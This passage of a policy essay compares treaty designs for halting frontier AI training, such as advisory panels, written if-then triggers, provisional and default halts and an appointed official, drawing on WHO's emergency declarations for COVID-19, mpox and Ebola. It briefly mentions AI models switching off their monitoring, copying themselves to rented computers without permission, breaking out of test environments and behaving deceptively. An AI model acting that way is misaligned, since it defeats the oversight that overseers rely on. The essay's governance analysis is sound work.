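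Experts may also soften a finding without any outside pressure, because they know what it will trigger. In 2014 the World Health Organization took about two months to declare the Ebola outbreak in West Africa an international emergency after staff had raised the possibility. Internal documents obtained by the Associated Press showed that officials worried about how the affected countries would react and about the damage to their economies. Such a declaration leads only to recommendations. An expert who could close down an industry by raising an estimate from 1.9 to 2.1 per cent would be far more reluctant, though one who fears loss of control might be tempted to round up.

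Suppose the members report only two thirds of the risk they believe exists. A threshold of 2 per cent then works like one of 3 per cent, and a panel that believes the risk is 2.7 per cent reports 1.8 per cent, which falls below the threshold. Governments could compensate by lowering the threshold to about 1.3 per cent, much as a central bank's target can offset its known bias towards inflation. But they would have to know how much the experts were understating the risk, and the experts might adjust their estimates again once they saw the new threshold.

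A more practical safeguard would be for the experts to record, before training starts, what they would conclude from each possible set of test results, such as a model switching off its monitoring in five of a hundred trials. Their estimates would still involve value judgements, but they would make those judgements before they knew whose model was about to be stopped. Softening weakens delegation by an unknown amount, but delegation is still worthwhile because even a threshold that has drifted from 2 to 3 per cent is well below the 6 per cent at which ministers would act.

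### Institutes that belong to governments

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would give the decision to the existing AI safety institutes. This raises a more serious problem, because the institutes belong to governments. The American institute has had three names since 2023, as administrations have changed their minds about its purpose.

A minister who can replace an institute's director, cut its budget or stop it from publishing can block a halt without having a vote on it, by making sure that no finding appears. The decision would look delegated to scientists, but in practice the minister would hold a private veto. He would not have to give reasons, which a good advisory design would require him to do. Voters could not easily blame him either, because officially the scientists would have found nothing.

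This objection defeats delegation to the institutes as they are now, but not to a body that governments cannot so easily control. The institutes could supply test results to an international panel, for example, and the panel could make the finding. But an American institute under pressure could still withhold its test results for an American model. Governments could counter this with a rule that missing evidence counts against the developer. The developer's own government would then have a reason to allow the results to be shared, because withholding them would stop the training anyway.

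Making the institutes independent by law would help less than it appears, if the experience of central banks is a guide. Other treaty members would learn more about an institute's independence from how often the government dismisses its director than from the statute. Most of the institutes are only a few years old, so members have little history to judge them by.

### Experts whom nobody can vote out

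Voters cannot dismiss a panel that orders a needless halt, but this matters less if the panel has less to decide. If governments write the threshold and the rule for uncertain estimates into the treaty, parliaments have already voted on how bad a loss of control would be and which kind of mistake is worse. The experts then decide only whether the facts meet that standard. Courts work in a similar way when unelected judges apply laws that elected politicians wrote.

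Letting experts decide is much more open to objection, and hard to defend on democratic grounds, if the treaty contains no written threshold. The experts would then decide what counts as an "unacceptable" risk, which means making value judgements on behalf of several billion people.

Even with a threshold, some value judgements will remain in the estimate, however carefully the rules are drafted. Citizens also need a way to correct mistakes. Parliaments could keep the power to change the threshold for future findings, but not for one already delivered, because ministers would then be deciding again when R is highest. A court could remove a member for taking bribes or hiding evidence. With those limits, governments could still hand some decisions to experts, although the experts' being unelected restricts which ones.

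### A state that refuses

A government that delegates the decision to a panel is promising to carry it out, and it can break that promise. When the panel reports 3 per cent, ministers still feel R and still command the inspectors. The formula above assumes that ministers will obey the panel.

Let K be the penalty for openly breaking the treaty, through sanctions, lost trade or other countries resuming their own training in response. A government bears C + R if it obeys, and the expected loss p × L plus K if it refuses, so it will obey if C + R is less than p × L + K. In the example, C + R is 3 and p × L is 1.5, so K has to be more than 1.5. If the risk is only just above 2 per cent, p × L is about 1 and K has to be about 2. In general, the agreed threshold holds only if breaking the treaty is at least as bad for ministers as the political pain of the halt.

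Delegation may also reduce R, because ministers carrying out a treaty obligation can blame the panel for a halt they would otherwise have to defend as their own choice. Central banks have long spared finance ministers the blame for high interest rates in the same way. If being able to blame the panel cuts R from 2 to 0.5, a K of 0.5 is enough. This benefit comes from making responsibility less clear, so supporters of delegation cannot claim it and also claim that accountability is unaffected.

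For most countries, a K of this size seems achievable, because the United States and China could impose serious penalties on them. It is much less certain that anyone could do the same to the United States or China, where the leading developers are based. If either would rather break the treaty than stop its own companies, delegation fails for the training runs that matter most, whichever experts are chosen. An advisory design would also fail in that country, since its ministers could vote against the halt. But under delegation, a government that wants to wait has to breach the treaty openly, and other members can respond to the breach.

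Treaty drafters can also reduce the number of steps between an adverse finding and a halt. A treaty could require companies to get a new permit every month to use a large cluster of chips, with permits lapsing after an adverse finding. A reluctant government would then have to act to keep training going, whereas under a shutdown order it could do so just by delaying. It could still defy the treaty by issuing its own permits, but it could not blame administrative delays.

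### A decision without practice

Central bankers and fishery scientists get frequent feedback. Inflation figures come out every month, and a bank that raised rates too far can lower them at its next meeting. NOAA Fisheries completed 180 stock assessments in the 2024 fiscal year and updates its stock status lists every quarter. The most recent update in *Fishery Stock Status Updates* gives the position at the end of March 2026. If fishermen catch too much, managers can reduce the next season's limit. People trust these experts partly because they have made many small mistakes and corrected them.

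A panel might activate a halt only once, and if no disaster follows, nobody will know whether the halt prevented one. Even with repeated trials, it would take a long time to learn how large the risk was. If the true risk of losing control in each two-year period were 1 per cent, the chance of getting through a hundred such periods safely would be about 37 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent if the risk were 3 per cent. Two centuries without a loss of control would therefore only begin to show whether the risk was above or below a 2 per cent threshold.

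Ministers would have no more practice than the experts, so the experts' inexperience is not a reason to prefer an advisory design. But it does weaken the argument that delegation will work for AI because it worked for interest rates and fisheries. Governments could give the panel some practice by having it regularly make forecasts that can be checked later, such as which safety tests the next generation of models will fail or how many agents will break out of their test environments within a year. A panel that forecast badly would have no claim to order a halt. Accurate forecasts would show that the panel understands current systems, but it would still be estimating the risk of a loss of control, an event none of its members had ever observed.

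## Designs that share the decision

Mixed designs are compromises that divide the decision between experts and governments. For example, a government that would never promise to obey a scientific panel might still let one stop a training run for a month. The four designs below differ most in what happens when nobody acts.

### A trigger written in advance

Governments can write the threshold for a halt into the treaty and leave experts to report only whether a model has crossed it. Once ministers have agreed on the threshold, testers examine each new model and a panel compares the results with the threshold. Training continues unless the panel reports that the model has crossed it, in which case the halt begins without another vote by ministers.

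This is close to a delegated design, but the experts have less to judge because governments have already set the threshold and written the rule for an estimate whose range falls on both sides of it.

AI researchers call this type of rule an if-then commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 primer from the Washington think tank Carnegie Endowment, gives the general form. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y, and must delay releasing the model or developing it further until those safeguards are in place. The main example is a model that could talk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. A developer could release it only if determined users reliably failed to get that advice, and could store it only where terrorists were very unlikely to steal the weights.

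An if-then commitment is milder than a halt, because a developer with good enough safeguards may continue development. Under OpenAI's framework in 2024, for example, the company would continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower, rather than "critical". A treaty could allow the same, but the experts would then have to judge the safeguards as well as the model.

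Bengio and colleagues describe if-then commitments as a key part of AI companies' safety frameworks. Since a company can rewrite its own framework, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that states should be able to verify and enforce companies' promises. The paper also points out that if-then commitments are attractive mainly because they settle who acts and how, without anyone having to predict when action will be needed.

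The trigger can be a level of risk, such as a 2 per cent chance of losing control, or a capability, such as a model's ability to copy itself to rented computers without permission. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, says that capabilities are easier to evaluate. Testers can watch a model try to copy itself, but they have to estimate the chance of losing control. A capability trigger still depends on an estimate of how dangerous the capability is, which governments make when they draft the treaty, probably with less evidence than the panel would have later.

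Testers often cannot measure a dangerous capability directly. The most informative test of whether a model can help novices make a weapon would be to give them the model and a laboratory and see whether they made one, which nobody should do. Testers therefore set easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology, but a model may pass these and still be a poor adviser. The Carnegie Endowment's primer proposes leaving a buffer by requiring safeguards once tests suggest that the capability is near. A wider buffer makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous model but stops more harmless ones.

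The AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether such red lines are useful, and even supporters saw problems. One participant called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A phrase like "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger well but is hard to measure, and another participant observed that making a line more concrete moves it further from the danger people fear.

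*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists conditions for a pause that people might have written in 2020, such as an AI system behaving deceptively or pretending to share its developers' aims. It argues that models have since met, or nearly met, all of these conditions, so companies should pause now. A sceptic could use the same list to argue that a 2020 treaty would have stopped models that turned out to be useful and mostly harmless. On either view, a written trigger needs regular revision, and each revision gives governments a chance to change it to spare a company they favour.

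### A halt that lapses

Under a provisional halt, the expert panel orders training to stop, and the order takes effect at once. Governments then have a fixed period to confirm it. If they do nothing, the order lapses and training resumes. MIRI's draft agreement has a rule of this kind for emergency changes to its compute limits.

A short halt is useful mainly because it gives time to learn more. For Government A in the earlier example, a year-long halt does 1 unit of harm and a loss of control would do 50. The panel's 3 per cent is the average of the estimates from two equally plausible models of the danger, one giving 1 per cent and the other 5. Suppose a month of further tests would show which model is right, and that a month's halt does a twelfth as much harm as a year's, or about 0.08 units.

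- If A lets training continue, its expected loss is 1.5 (3 per cent of 50).
- If A halts for the whole year, it loses 1.
- If A halts for a month and the tests point to 5 per cent, it extends the halt to a year and loses 1. If they point to 1 per cent, it lets training resume and expects to lose about 0.58, which is the month's cost plus 1 per cent of 50. The average is about 0.79.

Of the three options, the month's halt is best for A, even though A would have been willing to halt for the year. Government B, which would lose only 20 from a loss of control, gains nothing from waiting. It expects to lose 0.6 by continuing and about 0.64 by halting for a month first, because even a confirmed risk of 5 per cent would only bring it to its break-even point. B might still accept the month's halt, since the difference is small and A would object strongly to skipping it.

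The calculation depends on the tests being informative. If the panel knows no more after thirty days than before, the halt has caused losses without settling anything. The panel would then be tempted to issue a second order, then a third, until the halt was provisional only in name. Treaty drafters could prevent this by allowing another order only if the panel presents new evidence.

The bigger weakness is that governments can end the halt by doing nothing. A minister who opposes it can keep the matter off the agenda until the order lapses on the thirtieth day, without arguing with the panel. A duty to give reasons would help if it applied to letting an order lapse as well as to rejecting one. The developer's loss from a thirty-day halt does at least seem bearable, since Anthropic chose a minimum of six weeks when it delayed its own pretraining in November.

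### A halt that stays until governments lift it

A default halt also begins with the experts' finding, but training stays stopped until governments vote to end the halt. The choice of default can matter more than anyone's opinion of the evidence. If the treaty requires a two-thirds vote to act and the forty ministers are evenly split, neither side can win the vote, so a provisional halt ends and a default halt continues.

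The pause order in Scher and colleagues' draft comes close to this design, because the order stands unless the United States or China vetoes it. The draft is stricter about illegal runs. A government that discovers one must stop and report it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval.

Under a default halt, people who want training to resume have to make the case for it, so a developer has a strong reason to hand over its data. Ministers who want to protect the developer would also have to vote publicly to resume training, because letting a deadline pass would leave the halt in place.

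But governments can be as slow to lift a halt as they are to order one. If the finding was a false alarm and ministers take six months to agree that it was, the loss at the rate used above is 0.5, about six times the loss from a provisional halt that lapsed after a month. Experts who know how long a halt might last may also be slower to order one and may soften their findings, which is also a weakness of delegated designs.

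### An official who decides after advice

Governments can also appoint one person to decide. The official receives the experts' assessment, seeks a committee's advice, consults the countries concerned and then decides whether to declare an emergency. Neither the committee nor any government has to agree, and no emergency takes effect unless the official declares one.

The World Health Organization's (WHO) current rules, the International Health Regulations, created the "public health emergency of international concern" in 2005. The WHO's Director-General can declare one if an outbreak is extraordinary, threatens other countries and may need a coordinated response. An Emergency Committee of outside experts advises on whether to declare an emergency and on what countries should do. The Director-General also considers information from the affected countries, the scientific evidence and the risk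 of disrupting travel and trade. A declaration alerts countries and comes with recommendations that they have no obligation to follow.

#### COVID-19 and mpox

The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 to consider a new coronavirus in China. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had the power to declare an emergency but did not, because the members disagreed. He called them back on 30 January, when they advised him to declare one, and he did so that day. Between the two meetings, confirmed cases worldwide in WHO's daily situation reports rose from fewer than 600 to nearly 8,000, though more testing probably explains part of the rise. Many governments did little even after the declaration, so nobody can say how much the week's delay mattered.

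Tedros used the power differently with mpox, then called monkeypox. PAHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* records that he accepted the committee's advice after its meeting on 23 June 2022 and declared no emergency. The committee met again in July and again could not agree. Tedros declared an emergency anyway on 23 July, by which time mpox had reached more than 16,000 people in over 75 countries. Dawn's *Monkeypox outbreak constitutes global health emergency* reports that he confirmed at his press briefing that nine members had opposed a declaration and six had supported it. That count matches the committee of fifteen described in Health Policy Watch's *WHO Declares Global Public Health Emergency Over Monkeypox Virus Outbreak*.

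In July 2022, Tedros declared monkeypox an international emergency without the committee's endorsement, which no Director-General had done before, according to EATG's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* (2022). DW's *Monkeypox* (2022) quotes his explanation that the virus was spreading rapidly in new ways "about which we understand too little". He treated uncertainty as a reason to act, whereas in January 2020 disagreement among the experts had been a reason to wait. If the committee had made the decision by majority vote, there would have been no declaration.

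#### Ebola in 2026

Governments amended the rules after COVID-19, and the changes took effect in September 2025, according to allAfrica's *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm*. The amendments added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and left the decision with the Director-General.

The first big test came in May 2026. On 15 May, a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed that a rare species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to WHO Africa's *Ebola Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*. Tedros consulted the Congolese and Ugandan governments and declared an emergency on 17 May. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists the evidence he had: eight confirmed and 246 suspected cases in the Congolese province of Ituri, and two confirmed cases in Uganda's capital. Eight of the first thirteen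 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the real outbreak was much larger.

Tedros said he was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening the committee, according to Global News' *Ebola epidemic scale 'much larger' than known cases, WHO head says*. The committee met two days later and agreed with him. WHO issued the formal recommendations on 22 May, a week after the laboratory result. One person could raise the alarm in two days, while the experts needed about a week to settle what countries should do.

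The speed did not make up for late detection. A WHO scientist thought the virus had probably been circulating for a couple of months before anyone identified it. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 17 November, including 5,678 deaths. Fighting in the region was the greatest obstacle to the response, and no declaration could stop it. The AI equivalent of late detection would be a developer's internal model showing dangerous behaviour for two months before any tester saw it.

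#### Whether states followed the advice

When Tedros declared the Ebola emergency, WHO advised countries outside the region not to close borders or restrict travel and trade. It warned that such measures push people towards unmonitored crossings and hamper the response. The next day the United States announced restrictions on visitors from three African countries, as Scientific American's *U.S. bans travel from three African countries as Ebola outbreak spreads* (2026) reports. Canada followed with a 90-day entry ban, and the Bahamas, Jordan and Bahrain with 30-day bans, according to *Countries Expand Travel Restrictions Amid Rising Ebola Threat* (2026).

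Uganda closed its border with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, even though Tedros had consulted its government before the declaration. Uganda had also postponed a religious festival that can draw two million people, in line with WHO's advice on large gatherings. The European Union kept its borders open, even after Washington urged European countries in June to impose restrictions, according to Polity's *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026).

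On 30 May, WHO chief Tedros asked the countries that had closed borders or restricted travel because of Ebola to reconsider. The Express Tribune's *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* (2026) reports that he worries bans discourage governments from being open about outbreaks. An AI developer has the same reason to keep quiet about an alarming test result if reporting it leads to a halt.

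These examples do not establish a compliance rate, but they show that a declaration alone does not make governments comply. Governments ignored WHO by being more cautious than it wanted, and much of the harm fell on travellers and the affected countries. A government that ignored an AI halt would instead be less cautious than the official wanted, to spare its own companies. An official who could only recommend a halt would probably get less compliance than WHO has with Ebola, so a treaty would have to make the declaration binding.

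Member states can also use money to pressure the official. The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave WHO and owes about $260 million in dues, according to CNA's *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our 'dangerous' times* (2026). WHO's budget has shrunk by around 21 per cent. Tedros declared the Ebola emergency anyway, but an official who could stop American or Chinese companies would face much greater pressure.

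### Ten days before a training run

Suppose testers in the imaginary forty-country treaty report that further training of a new model carries a 3 per cent risk of losing control, with a range of 1 to 5 per cent. This time the threshold is 2 per cent, which lies inside the range. The testers' report arrives on day 0, and the developer will start the next training run on day 10.

Under an advisory design, the training run begins unless ministers vote for a halt by day 10. A thirty-day deadline for a reasoned decision would not help, because it would expire twenty days after training had started. Opponents of the halt would lobby ministers and would only have to persuade them to ask for more data.

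Under a delegated design, the panel must make its finding by day 10. It could adopt the testers' 3 per cent and stop the run, or decide that such a wide range does not show that the risk is above the threshold. The developer would spend the ten days trying to persuade the panel of the second view. If the panel finds against the model, ministers only have to send inspectors, and the halt continues until the panel changes its finding.

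A written trigger removes most of the panel's choice. If the treaty uses the central estimate, the panel confirms that 3 per cent is above the 2 per cent threshold and the run does not start. If the treaty requires the whole range to be above the threshold, the run goes ahead, because the range begins at 1 per cent. Lobbyists would have tried to influence that clause years earlier. During the ten days they would put pressure on the testers, since under the first rule lowering the central estimate to 1.9 per cent would let the run start.

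A provisional halt gives everyone more time. If the panel signs an order on day 9, it lasts until day 39, and ministers have until then to confirm it. If they do nothing, the order lapses and the run starts 29 days late. The panel faces intense pressure for a few days, and then the lobbying moves to the ministers.

A default halt begins the same way, but after day 10 the training run cannot start unless ministers vote to allow it. The developer would therefore press ministers to lift the halt, probably by offering new safeguards, and would have reason to finish those safeguards quickly.

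An appointed official would consult the developer's home government and seek the committee's advice, but could decide before the committee met. The official would have to act by day 10, or the run would start. Pressure would fall on the official and, less visibly, on whoever controls the official's budget and reappointment.

| Design | Who must act, and by when | If ministers then do nothing | Where pressure falls |
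|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Ministers vote for a halt by day 10 | The run starts on day 10 | Ministers |
| Delegated | The panel makes a finding by day 10 | The halt continues until the panel changes its finding | The panel |
| Written trigger | The panel reports by day 10 whether the estimate meets the treaty's rule | The halt continues while the estimate meets the rule | Treaty drafters beforehand, then testers |
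| Provisional halt | The panel orders a halt by day 10 (here day 9); ministers confirm it within thirty days | The run starts on day 39 | The panel briefly, then ministers |
| Default halt | The panel makes a finding by day 10 | The halt continues indefinitely | The panel, then ministers who could lift the halt |
| Appointed official | The official decides by day 10 | The official's decision stands | The official and whoever controls the post and budget |

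The third column assumes that the panel or the official has ordered a halt and that inspectors enforce it. If the testers had reported on day 11, the run would have started under all six designs. Only a rule requiring developers to get clearance before starting a run would protect against a late report. MIRI's draft has a rule like this for medium-sized runs, which need written approval.

### Matching the design to the danger

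A default halt suits a fast-moving risk best, because the danger could arrive while ministers are still arguing. A provisional halt might lapse before they finish. An official can act as quickly, but might hesitate, as Tedros did in January 2020. A written trigger is quick only if the drafters foresaw the danger, because a model that behaved in a new way might not meet any of their conditions.

The provisional halt is better when a finding is disputed. The two models behind the range of 1 to 5 per cent would lead Government A to different decisions, and a month of tests might show which model is right. If the tests do not, elected governments decide what to do about the remaining doubt. A written trigger would settle the dispute by a rule written without this evidence in mind, and an official would settle it by their own attitude to risk.

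Ministers have the best claim to decide when a false alarm would do great harm. In the earlier example of an epidemic, a year's halt causes a loss of 3, and the right threshold is 6 per cent, which is above the top of the panel's range. No result within that range could justify a halt, so even a month's pause would cause a needless loss of about 0.25. An advisory design avoids this loss, and a provisional halt that ministers may end early would limit it to a few days' worth.

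Treaty drafters cannot know which of these situations will come first, but they could let the panel's finding determine the kind of halt. If the panel's whole range lay above the threshold, such as 3 to 8 per cent with a threshold of 2 per cent, a default halt would begin. If the range straddled the threshold, as 1 to 5 per cent would, the halt would be provisional. The panel could then influence how long a halt lasted by widening or narrowing its range, so the treaty would also need a rule for calculating the range.
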